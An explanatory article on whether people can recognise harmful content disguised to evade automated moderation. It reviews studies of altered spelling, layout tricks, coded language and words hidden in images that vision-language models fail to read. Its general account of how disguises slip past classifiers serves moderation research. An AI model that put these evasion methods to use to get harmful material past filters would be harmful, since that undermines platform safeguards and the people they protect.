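# Can people detect disguised harmful content that automated moderation misses, and what should threat models assume?

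## What is disguised harmful content, and who is meant to catch it?

Disguised content is harmful material that someone has altered so that moderation software misses it while its intended readers still understand it. Researchers also call it obfuscated content. The material can be anything a platform's rules forbid, such as hate speech, threats, harassment or drug sales. The alterations range from a single swapped letter to a photograph in which a word is visible only from a distance.

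Platforms deal with harmful posts through content moderation. *What Is Content Moderation?*, an explainer from TSPA, a professional body for people who do this work, defines it as the process of reviewing what users post against the platform's policies. Part of this work is automated moderation, which is software that decides or recommends whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to a person. The rest is human review, in which a person employed by the platform to apply its rules makes a decision on a post.

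Disguised harmful content relies on moderation software failing to read something that a person can read. Human readers make up for this failure only if someone with the power to remove the post sees it before the damage is done.

A harmless example will serve throughout. Imagine a gardening forum whose rules ban the word "turnip", and a member who writes "turn1p".

### The route of a post

For *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), the UK communications regulator Ofcom drew on two years of discussions with six service providers. The report outlines a simplified process that most large services roughly follow. Software first compares each upload with databases of material already known to break the rules, and blocks copies. This works well against images that circulate repeatedly, but a newly typed "turn1p" matches nothing in the databases, so the post goes live, typically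 within seconds.

At about the same time, a classifier, which is a model trained on examples labelled by people, estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system acts on it. That system can delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or escalate it, which means sending it to a human review team (Meta, 2022). Services tend to delete posts automatically when the classifier is very confident, as is often the case with spam, and send less certain cases to human reviewers.

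A successful disguise avoids both removal and escalation. If the classifier treats "turn1p" as an ordinary word, it gives the post a low score instead of marking it as doubtful, so the post stays up and is not escalated.

The other main way a post reaches a reviewer is through a report from someone who has seen it. Some services also check popular posts; TikTok, for example, says its systems may send videos with many views to moderators for further review. Ofcom says moderators usually see only what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported, although a few services screen everything by hand before publication. Even a reported post may not reach a person. When Meta's technology can analyse a reported post, Meta lets it take action or leave the post alone without human review. A complaint about "turn1p" might therefore be handled by the same sort of software that allowed the post the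 first time.

Posts that reach the human queue often stay visible while they wait for review. Meta ranks them by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Ofcom illustrates the difficulty with two posts, one probably very hateful and drawing 100 views an hour, the other perhaps mildly harmful and drawing 10,000. People can still see one while the reviewer deals with the other. A review can lead to removal, but TSPA also lists bans, temporary suspensions, reduced visibility, labels, loss of advertising income and referral to the police.

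Users can normally appeal when a platform removes their post. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, makes this a right. The European Commission counts 165 million appealed decisions since the law began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That is not the error rate of moderation as a whole, since people appeal when they think they have a case. An appeal also doesn't necessarily mean that a person will review the post. The law requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, but Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, argues that this wording allows staff to oversee the process without examining each complaint.

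Moderation varies by platform. Private messaging services rely more on filters and user controls, and communities on Reddit or Discord have volunteer moderators who enforce local rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to AI-first enforcement wherever the new systems consistently outperform the old ones in testing. People will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the highest-stakes decisions, including final rulings on appeals against losing an account. An ordinary post that uses altered spelling does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

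### The people along the route

The claim that people can spot disguised harmful content is ambiguous, because "people" could mean any of several groups, most of which cannot remove it.

The intended audience understands the message best. That audience may be sympathisers, who have no reason to report it, or the target of the abuse, who has strong reason to. Bystanders, who come across the post by accident, can report it if they notice the message and think reporting is worth the trouble.

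Front-line moderators can take a post down, but they often see less of its context than a bystander does. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The Markup (2024) that his team judged individual posts with barely any information beyond the post itself. If someone spelled out a slur across a series of images, he said, a moderator would not be able to tell. This is one person's account of his own team, though someone else The Markup interviewed had heard similar things.

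Appeal reviewers look at decisions that somebody contests, so they are poorly placed to catch a harmful post whose disguise worked. Its author has no reason to appeal, and only a user whose report the platform rejected is likely to bring them the post. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, EU law extends the right to contest decisions to rejected notices of illegal content.

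Auditors check the system more than the individual post. Some work inside the company. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* mentions periodic checks that reviewers apply policies consistently. Others come from outside. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) governs independent audits of very large platforms by organisations that the platforms contract. Meta has also used a simpler form of auditing, in which people label samples of content views to estimate how much harmful material users see. Sometimes two people label a sample and a third breaks ties. These labellers can come across a post that no classifier flagged and no user reported, but only after at least one user has seen it.

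### Families of disguise

Altered spelling is the most familiar kind of disguise. The writer repeats letters, drops them, spaces them out or replaces them with lookalike characters, as in "turn1p". Chan, in *Online hate*, describes a tool that restores standard spelling before the text goes through an existing filter. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, assembled a test set from alterations that people had used on social platforms. They found that some had a second meaning, with capital letters picking out a word inside the word (a mild example would be "TurNIP").

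Another family of disguises uses layout and typography. For example, a paragraph about compost can contain the letters of "turnip", positioned or styled so that a reader notices them. Software that receives the paragraph as a plain sequence of text loses those visual cues and processes it only as a paragraph about compost.

A writer can also make a picture out of text characters, such as rows of punctuation marks that form large letters. The text is meaningless when read one character at a time. Words or symbols can be hidden in images in a similar way. For example, the hedges and shadows in a photograph of a garden can together spell a word.

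Coded language doesn't alter the surface of the text. Instead, members of the forum agree to call the turnip "the purple one", or to use an emoji for it. Meta says its newer AI systems can follow regional code words, emoji meanings and slang as they change, though this is the company's own claim about early results. Coded language differs from the other families because a human reviewer from outside the group may understand it no better than the software does.

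### Why a disguise has to stay readable

Disguised content has to get past the filter and stay readable to people, which limits how much its author can change. A member who replaces "turnip" with "xqzzv" will get past a filter, but readers won't understand the word. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) build their study around an attacker who must meet both requirements with an ordinary user account and no inside knowledge of the moderation system.

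Some evidence suggests that disguising text can make it harder for people to read. Ye and colleagues placed real-world alterations into 2,120 sentences and asked crowd workers to judge each one against the clean original. They dropped the tasks in which workers had failed to locate the altered word, which left 1,707 sentences. Workers accepted 1,339 of these, about 78%, as good alterations, but they rejected more than 30% of the sentences with dropped letters or special characters. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the lost letters, which make the original word harder to recover. However, the workers were rating quality, and an alteration can seem clumsy but still be legible. The study shows that people find some disguises worse than others, but not that they were unable to read the ones they rejected.

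Making the software less literal would also make it remove harmless posts that resemble harmful ones. A filter loose enough to catch every variant of "turnip" will start removing "turn up at noon". Meta gives a real example: a misleading health image, a screenshot of that image, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. People can tell these apart fairly easily, but software will miss the screenshot if it matches too strictly and remove millions of innocent posts if it matches too loosely.

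### Four steps between a post and a human decision

It helps to split human detection into four steps, because people can fail at any of them.

1. Reading: the person is physically able to make out the message. Someone who looks at the garden photograph on a small screen may not be able to see the letters in the hedges at any level of effort.
2. Noticing: the person spots the message without a prompt. Plenty of people could read the hedges if told to look, and scroll past them otherwise.
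3. Understanding: the person knows what the message means. "The purple one" is easy to read and tells a newcomer nothing.
4. Judging: the person decides that the message breaks a rule. A member who quotes "turn1p" in order to complain about it may have broken none.

If 90% of the people who reached each step got through it, only about 66% would get through all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Researchers often measure just one of these steps and do the others for the participants. The workers in the *NoisyHate* study knew that every sentence contained an altered word and had the clean version next to it, so they never had to pick out a suspicious post from a normal feed. That was reasonable for checking the quality of a dataset, but the result doesn't estimate how many such posts a busy moderator would catch. In Sklar's example, the failure occurs at a different step, because the moderator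 reads each image without trouble but has no means of understanding the series.

### The basic measures

Suppose that members of the gardening forum publish 10,000 posts in a day, that 50 of these break the turnip rule, and that 20 of the 50 are disguised.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are harmful | 50 of 10,000 posts: 0.5% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful items that an automated system flags | 30 of the 50 harmful posts: 60% |
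| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that a person or system wrongly flags | 199 of the 9,950 harmless posts: 2% |
| Recognition rate | Share of disguised harmful items in which people correctly identify the harmful message | 16 of the 20 disguised posts: 80% |

An overall detection rate can hide a low detection rate for disguised posts. If the 30 flagged posts consist of 28 plain ones and 2 disguised ones, the detection rate for disguised posts is 10%, compared with a recognition rate of 80%. Yang and colleagues report an even wider gap between their human participants and the moderation systems they tested. However, a recognition rate comes from people whom researchers have asked to look. Recognizing disguised posts in a study doesn't remove them from the forum, where 18 are still up.

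False positives matter because harmless posts are so numerous. The forum's software has flagged 229 posts, and only 30 of them, about 13%, are harmful. The same system can look excellent or mediocre depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook, so roughly 9 actions in 100 were mistakes. The two figures cover different periods, but they would be compatible even for the same period, because the first counts mistakes as a share of everything posted and the second as a share of enforcement actions.

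Prevalence figures also need careful reading. The table counts posts, but Meta counts views because it reasons that widely viewed posts can do more harm. It estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or 7 to 8 in every 10,000. Such an estimate depends on labelling the samples correctly, which Meta says AI tools now help to do. If a human or AI labeller misses a disguise, the post is counted as harmless, so official figures are most likely to leave out the most successful disguises. Undetected videos are likewise missing from YouTube's report, cited by Ofcom, that automated flagging was the first to detect 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023.

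A threat model describes who attacks a system, what they want, know and can do, and which defences they face. For the forum, it might describe one member with an ordinary account who wants 100 people to read the banned word and can make 5 attempts before being suspended. The defences are software that catches 10% of disguised posts and a volunteer who reviews reports each evening. Whether to count the volunteer as a defence depends on when the other members read the forum. If most of them read it at lunchtime, they will have seen the post before the volunteer deletes it.

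## Can people recognise disguised harmful text?

People can usually recognise disguised harmful text if they know there is something to find and take the time to look. Yang and colleagues showed 250 people text disguised in 21 ways. Participants identified the harmful message 80% of the time on average, and 92% of the time for the most recognisable version. Reading research explains much of this success and suggests that people who are skimming would do worse.

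### Why people can read what software misses

A reader who sees "turn1p" on the gardening forum can clearly identify five letters, the "1" looks much like an "i", and only one English word fits. According to *The 'Cambridge email'*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, the brain gathers evidence about the letters only until it has enough to settle on a word. One of the unit's researchers built a computer model that works this way and can turn a jumbled paragraph back into ordinary English.

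People recognise words mostly by their letters, though reading may feel like taking in whole words. The unit cites experiments with very faint print, in which how well people read words depended entirely on how well they could identify the separate letters. People can still read "Turn1p" because they tolerate a good deal of distortion in a letter. *Breaking the boundaries*, a paper on word recognition, describes a theory in which the layers of neurons that identify letters allow for changes in shape. It cites an experiment in which people responded faster to the word "MATERIAL" when they had just glimpsed "M4T3R14L", whose digits resemble the missing letters.

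Context narrows the options further. Short words such as "the" and "and" show how a sentence is structured, so a reader can often predict what kind of word comes next. Layout also helps, because a reader can notice words that stand out from a paragraph and read them as a group.

A text classifier gets much less information than a human reader. Before it processes a post, another program splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and gives each token a number. "Turnip" might be a single token, while "turn1p" might become "turn", "1" and "p". Nothing in the number for "1" indicates that the character looks like an "i". This step also removes most information about colour and position on the page.

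Models can learn only a little about characters' appearance from text alone. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, trained a language model on a standard collection of a billion words and checked which characters it represented as most similar to "i". Nearly all were Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters that look nothing like it. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, got better results from a newer model that works on the raw bytes of text. After training on people's judgments, it predicted with about 84% accuracy whether an altered word was legible. They suggest that the web pages in its original training data contained many lookalike characters in place of ordinary ones.

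### What altered spelling costs a reader

In September 2003 a message citing nonexistent research at Cambridge University spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter so long as the first and last are in the right place. The message was itself jumbled but very easy to read, which made the claim persuasive.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. The researchers had swapped letters in all the longer content words, about 40% of all words. Students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swapped letters were inside the word, 189 when they were at the end and 163 when they were at the beginning, a slowdown of 36%.

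The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. Missing a few words matters more in a harmful post than in most reading, because the offence may depend on a single altered word, and a reader can follow the rest of the post without it.

Replacing letters disrupts reading more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when lookalike letters replaced some of those inside words, although comprehension did not suffer. This condition is the closest match to "turn1p". Comprehension suffered in every other condition, and reading took four times as long when dissimilar letters replaced the first letters of words. These figures come from sentences with many altered words, so a post with only one would presumably slow people down much less.

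Replacing letters with digits also makes text harder to read. *Eye movements when reading words with $YMβOL$ and NUM83R5* (2009) found this in ordinary silent reading, using sentences such as "YESTERDAY I SAW THE SECRE74RY WORKING VERY HARD". Earlier experiments, which flashed a word on a screen for a fraction of a second, had suggested that people convert digits into letters with almost no effort. The effect of combining several alterations is less clear. *Reading without spaces* mentions two earlier studies of swapped letters in text with and without spaces, which had contradictory results.

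A 25-word comment takes about six seconds to read at 255 words a minute and about nine at 163. Someone who has spotted their own name in the comment will spend the extra three seconds, but someone scrolling past has no reason to.

Slower reading doesn't necessarily alert people that anything is wrong. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit describes a 1976 doctoral thesis in which one fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a full page of muddled text. The unit also says elsewhere that people are quite often unaware of such misspellings. A person can therefore understand a disguised word without realising it was disguised.

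The 2003 message was also a favourable example. Short words can't change much under its rule, the sentences are fairly predictable, and one of them leaves eight of its fifteen words intact. The unit's alternative opening, "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", also keeps the first and last letters of each word in place, but it is much harder to read.

### How Yang and colleagues tested recognition

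Selection matters just as much in the study by Yang and colleagues, who looked for disguises that people could read. They placed short harmful sentences inside glowing reviews of hotels, restaurants, films, music and products, and used spacing, emphasis and arrangement to make the harmful words visible to people. They combined these features into 108 presentations, recruited 370 people through Prolific, an online research panel, and ran two rounds of surveys.

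In the first round, 120 participants answered 20 questions. In each, they compared two presentations of the same harmful text and chose the one that made it easier to recognise. They could also answer that both were equally easy, that neither seemed harmful, or that they couldn't tell. A presentation's score was the share of its appearances in which participants chose it or rated the two as equal. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the 21 highest-scoring presentations.

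These scores are relative, so even if a presentation wins every comparison, its score doesn't show how many people would have found the message on their own. The second round was meant to measure that.

The study's 250 participants, 50 for each type of review, all used phones. They saw 21 passages one at a time and said whether they recognised harmful content fully, partly or not at all. Anyone who recognised something then typed the words they had found. The researchers kept the ten presentations with recognition rates of at least 80%, and used the one with the highest rate, 92%, for their main test of moderation software. The software missed most of the material disguised in this way.

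Two further surveys contained only harmless text, to check whether people who have read a warning about harmful language then see it where there is none.

| Survey | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 120 | Choose the more recognisable of two presentations | 108 presentations reduced to 21 |
| Second round | 250 | Find the harmful content and write it out | Recognition rates of 72% to 92%, with an average of 80% |
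| Harmless text, one passage at a time | 122 | Say whether the passage is harmful | False positive rate of 2.74% |
| Harmless text, two passages at a time | 125 | Say whether each passage is harmful | False positive rate of 3.40% |

The table shows recognition rates after the researchers checked participants' typed answers. Participants reported fully recognising the harmful content 83% of the time on average, with a range of 74% to 94%. The average fell to 80% after the researchers compared each answer with the hidden sentence, first with automatic measures of shared words and similar meaning, then by hand.

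The drop was small because larger errors partly cancelled out. Some participants claimed full recognition but typed only the one or two most offensive words. Others said they had seen only some of the harmful content but then reproduced the whole sentence. A few copied words from the survey question, which the researchers recoded as no recognition. For some presentations, the rate rose after checking. A survey without the text box would have come close to the right average but misclassified many individuals.

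Moderation also doesn't usually require a person to recognise the full text. Someone who recognises one slur in a ten-word threat has enough to report the post.

### What the 92% measures

The 92% recognition rate is for the best of 21 presentations, and the 80% average covers only those 21. The researchers selected them from 108 presentations, eliminating the other 87 on the basis of comparisons. Nobody knows how often people would recognise those 87, so neither figure is a recognition rate for disguised text in general.

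The design implies that each of the 250 participants saw that presentation once, which gives the 92% a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Choosing the highest scorer tends to exaggerate its score, and no new group of participants repeated the measurement. With that many answers, though, the exaggeration is probably small. The small number of texts is a bigger limitation. The second round used 105 passages for 21 presentations, or five each, so a few unusually easy or difficult sentences could have changed the result.

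The participants had also read a warning about harmful language, and every question asked them whether they could see any. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more vigilant than in everyday life, and say the rates describe informed and attentive readers.

The harmless surveys only partly deal with this problem. Participants called innocent reviews harmful only about 3% of the time, so the warning didn't lead to many false alarms. But the surveys can't show whether it made people look harder. Testing that would require a group who read the same disguised passages without a warning and then described what they had read.

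Every passage in the second round contained something harmful. Participants had to type out the hidden sentence, so they couldn't have succeeded by guessing. But someone who has found a message in each of the first ten passages has good reason to keep searching the eleventh. Harmful posts are rare in an ordinary feed, and that rarity makes people more likely to miss them.

Participants also had time to search. The researchers expected the 31-question survey to take 17 to 25 minutes, or about 33 to 48 seconds per question. They rejected and replaced people who consistently answered within two or three seconds. This is a sensible way to remove careless responses from a paid survey, but it also removes the behaviour that most resembles scrolling through a feed.

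The study did not select participants for moderation experience. They were adults from 31 countries who were comfortable with English, and about seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Trained reviewers might do better because of practice, or worse because of fatigue and quotas, but we can't tell which from this study.

Of the four steps in human detection, the surveys measured reading and some understanding. They didn't measure noticing, because participants had been warned. The 92% figure therefore applies best to people who have also been alerted, such as the target of a harassment campaign who expects abuse and looks for it, or a reviewer who opens a post because a user has reported it and explained what is wrong. The rate is probably lower for a bystander who has come to read about a hotel, but we can't tell from the study how much lower.

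### How much alteration people can read through

Other researchers have studied legibility using text without harmful content, which makes it easier to see what people can physically read. Eger and colleagues showed six university employees and students with native or near-native English ordinary sentences in which a program had replaced characters with lookalikes. The participants typed what they thought each original sentence was. Each character had between a 20% and an 80% chance of being replaced, depending on the condition.

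The researchers measured mistakes by counting the fewest single-character changes that would turn the participant's sentence into the original, then dividing by the length of the longer sentence. Typing "turnup" for "turnip" would give an error rate of about 17%. Even at the highest level of alteration, participants recovered at least 93% of characters on average. When the program only added accents to letters, participants were practically unaffected. They reproduced 75% of those sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. Most mistakes in the unaltered sentences were copying slips, such as the wrong style of quotation mark.

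The 93% of characters recovered doesn't convert easily into a recognition rate, because the errors could be spread across many words that are still readable or concentrated in a few that are not. Numbers were especially difficult to recover, presumably because context gives little help with them. A bag of compost, for example, could cost 40 or 90. The sample was also small, and the six participants were motivated because they knew they were solving a puzzle. Still, they had to produce the text themselves, which is better evidence that they could read it than just saying they could.

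Seth and colleagues ran a much larger study with a simpler task. They recruited 150 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them two altered versions of a word without revealing the original. Participants chose the more legible version or answered that both or neither were legible. The researchers collected judgments on more than 21,000 pairs and made the comparisons harder in successive rounds. They excluded 686 people who failed an initial quality check, many of whom had submitted spam.

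Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1% of pairs, and at least two agreed on 92.7%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because three people choosing at random among four answers would produce at least one match 62.5% of the time. They would all agree only about 6% of the time, however, so the 49.1% shows that people broadly share a sense of what is legible. People still disagree a lot in borderline cases, where one reader may find a word clear and another can't make it out.

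The amount of alteration was a poor guide to legibility. A statistical model given only the number of letters changed, and how far down a list of lookalikes the replacements came, predicted people's verdicts correctly 68% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. A model that processed pictures of the words reached 87%. Legibility evidently also depends on which letters changed and what replaced them. A platform therefore can't assume that people can't read a post just because its author altered most of the characters.

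Participants in this study never typed the word they thought they saw, so they could call a word legible while misreading it. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to "ban", which someone who doesn't know the original would read as "ban" and call perfectly legible. The researchers left out words of fewer than four letters to reduce this problem. However, participants saw the words without a surrounding sentence, which made the task harder than normal reading, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on legibility in context.

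Both experiments support the general finding that people can read heavily altered text, and software did much worse than people in both. Neither result is directly comparable with the 92%, because one is a count of characters and the other is a count of opinions about isolated words, while Yang and colleagues counted hidden sentences that people found and wrote down.

### Disguises that real users wrote

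The alterations in these legibility experiments came from programs that picked characters more or less at random. People who disguise their own posts choose more carefully because they want readers to understand what they wrote. Ye and colleagues report in the 2025 version of *NoisyHate* that real users' alterations have different characteristics from those that algorithms generate.

The dataset is partly realistic and partly artificial. The sentences came from public comments on a platform called Civil Comments, and the researchers altered one important word in each. Real people wrote both the comments and the disguises, but each comment and its disguise usually came from different people on different occasions. The rest of the sentence was intact, so readers also had as much context as they could expect.

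Five workers from North America rated each sentence after reading a short guide with examples of good and bad alterations. A five-second countdown stopped them from rushing, and they had to click on the altered word before rating the sentence. Ye and colleagues dropped sentences where workers had clicked in the wrong place. They attributed these errors to carelessness, the obvious explanation, but some workers may not have noticed the alteration, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

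The workers were most likely to accept alterations that kept every letter and used capitals to pick out a second word, as in "TurNIP". They approved 78% of sentences overall, but they had the answer in front of them, so this figure isn't comparable to the 80% average in the study by Yang and colleagues, which measures how often people found a message without being shown it. On recognition, *NoisyHate* mainly provides evidence that many disguises in actual use make sense to strangers.

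### The trade-off between concealment and legibility

How much the need to keep disguised text readable helps moderators depends on whether the changes that confuse software also confuse people.

People can sometimes recognise disguised harmful text, depending on how it is altered. Text with letters replaced by blanks did badly with human readers in the comparisons by Yang and colleagues, as did words with missing letters in *NoisyHate*. Heavier alteration also led to more mistakes in the experiment by Eger and colleagues, except when the program only added accents.

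But Yang and colleagues found only a weak relationship overall between how well people recognised a presentation and how often software detected it. People easily recognised several presentations that the tested systems almost never detected. This is what one would expect if people and software rely on different information. Emphasis and layout help a person find the message but don't help software that discards them. Someone using such disguises may not face much of a trade-off between being understood by people and evading software.

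Better software can create a trade-off between avoiding detection and staying readable. People read accented text almost perfectly, but Seth and colleagues noticed that a widely used language model removes simple accents during normal text processing, so accented letters barely affected it. An author who still wanted to avoid detection would have to alter the text more heavily, and some readers would no longer be able to read it. Detectors that take layout into account could have the same effect on disguises that rely on it.

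Even then, the author doesn't need every reader to recognise the message. If 1,000 people saw a post and recognised it at the rates from the second survey, which are probably too high for casual readers, 920 would recognise the message in the most legible of the 21 presentations and 720 in the least legible. An author may accept the lower figure to stay online.

Legibility also determines how many people can report the message. If 1% of those who recognise it report it, the more legible version would attract about nine reports and the less legible one about seven. The timing of the first report matters too. If it comes from the tenth reader rather than the nine-hundredth, moderators could remove the message before the readers in between see it.

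## Can people see harmful messages hidden in pictures?

Anyone who can read "turn1p" can read it at any ordinary distance from the screen, but a word hidden in a picture may be visible only from farther away. Someone may see "turnip" in the garden photograph from across the room, lose it when they sit down at the desk, and never suspect it if they started at the desk. Two recent studies of harmful pictures got different results, mostly because the researchers kept different pictures and asked people to do different things. In one, people who searched for hidden words found 96% to 98% of them. In the other, three experts missed a third of the messages at first sight.

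### Why a shape can appear only from a distance

A picture contains information at several levels of detail, from fine (edges, textures and thin lines) to coarse (broad patches of light and dark). In the garden photograph, the leaves and twigs are fine detail, and the hedges and shadows that spell "turnip" are coarse.

In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) combined the coarse patches of one picture with the fine detail of another. One of their examples looks like a bicycle from nearby and a motorcycle from a few metres away. As the viewer steps back, the eye loses fine detail first, so the thin lines of the bicycle fade and the patches that form the motorcycle remain. Squinting has much the same effect.

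This explains why people see the motorcycle from far away, but not why they miss it up close, where the patches are still visible. The patches have no clear outlines, so the viewer's visual system has to group them into an object, and it favours simple arrangements. Up close, the sharp lines of the bicycle compete with that grouping and make the patches look like shadows. Oliva and colleagues say that once one interpretation dominates, it is almost impossible to switch to the other by conscious effort, so the viewer has to move closer or farther away. *SemVink* (2025), a paper on hidden content in AI-generated images, also links such pictures to classic research on grouping, in which people resolve an ambiguous image through adjustments such as squinting.

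Shrinking a picture has much the same effect as stepping back from it, so a hidden word can be easier to read on a phone than on a large monitor. Shrinking also makes letters drawn in thin lines unreadable. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, using 300 pictures that each showed one harmless phrase in thin outlines and another in soft shading. Ten people wrote down whatever text they could read, with no time limit and no fixed viewing distance. At full size, they read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones. In thumbnails, they read none of the outlined phrases and 98.7% of the shaded ones.

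What people see in these pictures also depends on whether they see them large or small first. Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, created images of faces with one expression in the fine detail and another in the coarse patches. Participants walked towards or away from a face and stopped when the two expressions looked equally strong. Those who walked away kept seeing the fine detail about a metre farther than their judgments from fixed positions predicted. Those who approached showed no such lag.

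The first experiment had only eight participants, but Brady and Oliva found the same pattern in 18 people who watched faces shrink or grow on a monitor. The effect was about half as large in 14 people who looked at scenes. All of them could see the two original images next to the combined one, so they didn't have to discover a hidden image. Still, a moderator who opens a picture at full size and gradually zooms out may keep seeing an innocent garden longer than one who starts with the thumbnail.

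### Viewers who don't suspect a second picture

The best evidence on unsuspecting viewers comes from an experiment with harmless scenes. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, asked 24 adults to name the scene in each of a series of pictures. The first six pictures had a recognisable scene at one level of detail and meaningless noise at the other. Half the participants got the scene in the coarse patches and half in the fine detail.

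The researchers then switched, without a pause or an announcement, to 12 pictures that each contained two scenes, such as a city in the coarse patches and a highway in the fine detail. People who had practised on coarse scenes named the coarse one 73% of the time, and those who had practised on fine detail named the fine one 72% of the time.

Afterwards, the experimenter pointed out both scenes in one of these pictures and asked participants whether they had noticed any others like it. All but one of the 24 said they had seen only one scene at a time, and they were surprised to learn that two thirds of the pictures had contained two. Several had thought the pictures were just noisy, as if they were looking through a dirty window.

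A follow-up repeated the double pictures more often, and 4 of 16 students noticed them. The other 12 named a scene, such as a highway, 29 milliseconds faster on average when the same kind of scene had been present but unnoticed in the previous picture. Their visual systems had registered the hidden scene without their noticing it.

The experiment made the second scene unusually easy to miss. Each picture appeared for 135 milliseconds, about a seventh of a second, as an animation that tends to keep viewers focused on one level of detail. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has longer and can look again, so the figure of 23 in 24 can't be used to estimate how many users would miss a hidden slur. But the experiment establishes that people can look straight at a picture, correctly name what is in it, and not notice that it contains something else.

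### CamHarmTI and its two human tests

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied harmful posts directly in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. Their dataset, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts covering hate speech, threats, harassment, extremism and encouragement of self-harm. Each post combines an innocent caption with a picture that shows an unfinished sentence and hides the missing word. A harmless equivalent would be a garden photograph captioned "A lovely afternoon", with "Nobody likes" printed along the top and "rain" hidden in the hedges.

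Some of the hidden words are made of real objects, such as shells laid out as letters. Others emerge from the arrangement of a whole scene, and the rest from slight changes in brightness.

In the first of two tests, 114 participants each judged whether six posts, two of each type, contained harmful information. Nobody told them that the pictures might hide words. In the second test, four people were told to inspect 300 posts each and identify any hidden words.

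| Type of hidden word | No warning, on phones: posts judged harmful | No warning, on computers: posts judged harmful | Told to search: words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of objects | 70% | 68% | 97% |
| Formed by the scene | 71% | 64% | 96% |
| Changes in brightness | 89% | 68% | 98% |

The paper's abstract mentions experiments on 100 people and reports that humans easily recognise such content, with over 95.75% accuracy. That figure comes from the four searchers, who found 383 of the 400 words formed by scenes. Readers of the abstract would naturally attribute it to the larger group, whose results for the same type of picture were 71% and 64%.

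The two tests asked different questions, so the difference between their results may not be the effect of a warning. A participant in the first test could call a post harmful without finding the hidden word, perhaps because a sentence that breaks off after "You are a" looks like the start of an insult. Guessing between two answers would also give about 50%.

All six posts were harmful, so someone who called every post harmful would have scored 100%. Without harmless posts, we can't tell how much of the score came from recognising the hidden messages and how much from general suspicion. One AI model in the same study labelled many posts harmful without reading the hidden word. It flagged 38.9% of the posts with scene-formed words as harmful, but read the word in only 0.4% of them.

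Li and colleagues placed the unfinished sentence at the top or bottom of the picture to lead viewers to the missing word in the middle. People who hide real harmful messages may also add such a clue, since they want readers to find the message. People would probably notice fewer hidden words in pictures without a sentence to complete.

Li and colleagues also report that people on phones did better than people on computers, and suggest display size and pixel density as reasons. Research on viewing distance makes this plausible, but the reported figures are inconsistent, which makes the comparison too uncertain to rely on. Li and colleagues count 17 computer users, who would have given 34 answers for each type of picture, and no number of correct answers out of 34 produces the reported 64.39%. All six percentages would fit groups of 66 and 14 people, but only if someone had swapped the phone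 and computer results in at least one row.

### What AI models saw in the same pictures

Li and colleagues gave the posts to 12 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. As a control, they also showed the models the same wording in black letters on a white background, and the models read 49% to 100% of those words. They read 29% to 91% of the words made of objects, which have fairly ordinary letter shapes, but none read more than 2.1% of the words formed by scenes. The abstract attributes the 2.1% to ChatGPT-4o, but in the results table that score belongs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and ChatGPT-4o scored 0.3%.

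The models had more warning than the 114 people in one respect, because they were told that the image contained text that might be harmful and that they should copy it out. This hint was weak, since a model could copy only the visible half of the sentence. The models were also told to judge only the literal wording and not to complete unfinished phrases, whereas people were free to follow a hunch, so the two sets of harm judgments are hard to compare. It is fairer to compare the words that the models read with the words that the four searchers found, although only the searchers knew that the words were hidden.

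The researchers also chose the pictures in a way that widened the gap. They scored each one partly on how well it hid its word from text-reading software, discarded low scorers, and then checked by hand that people could read the words in the rest. CamHarmTI shows that people can read many pictures that these models can't, but not how common such pictures are among all attempts to hide a word.

Further training at least partly fixed the models' weakness. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 500 posts of each type, changing only the part of each model that processes images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from reading 0.5% of scene-formed words to 89%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2% to 68%. The average gain across both models and all three types was about 56 percentage points. The abstract reports this figure as Qwen's alone, but Qwen's average gain was about 63 points. Neither model's score on a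 standard test of general ability fell much.

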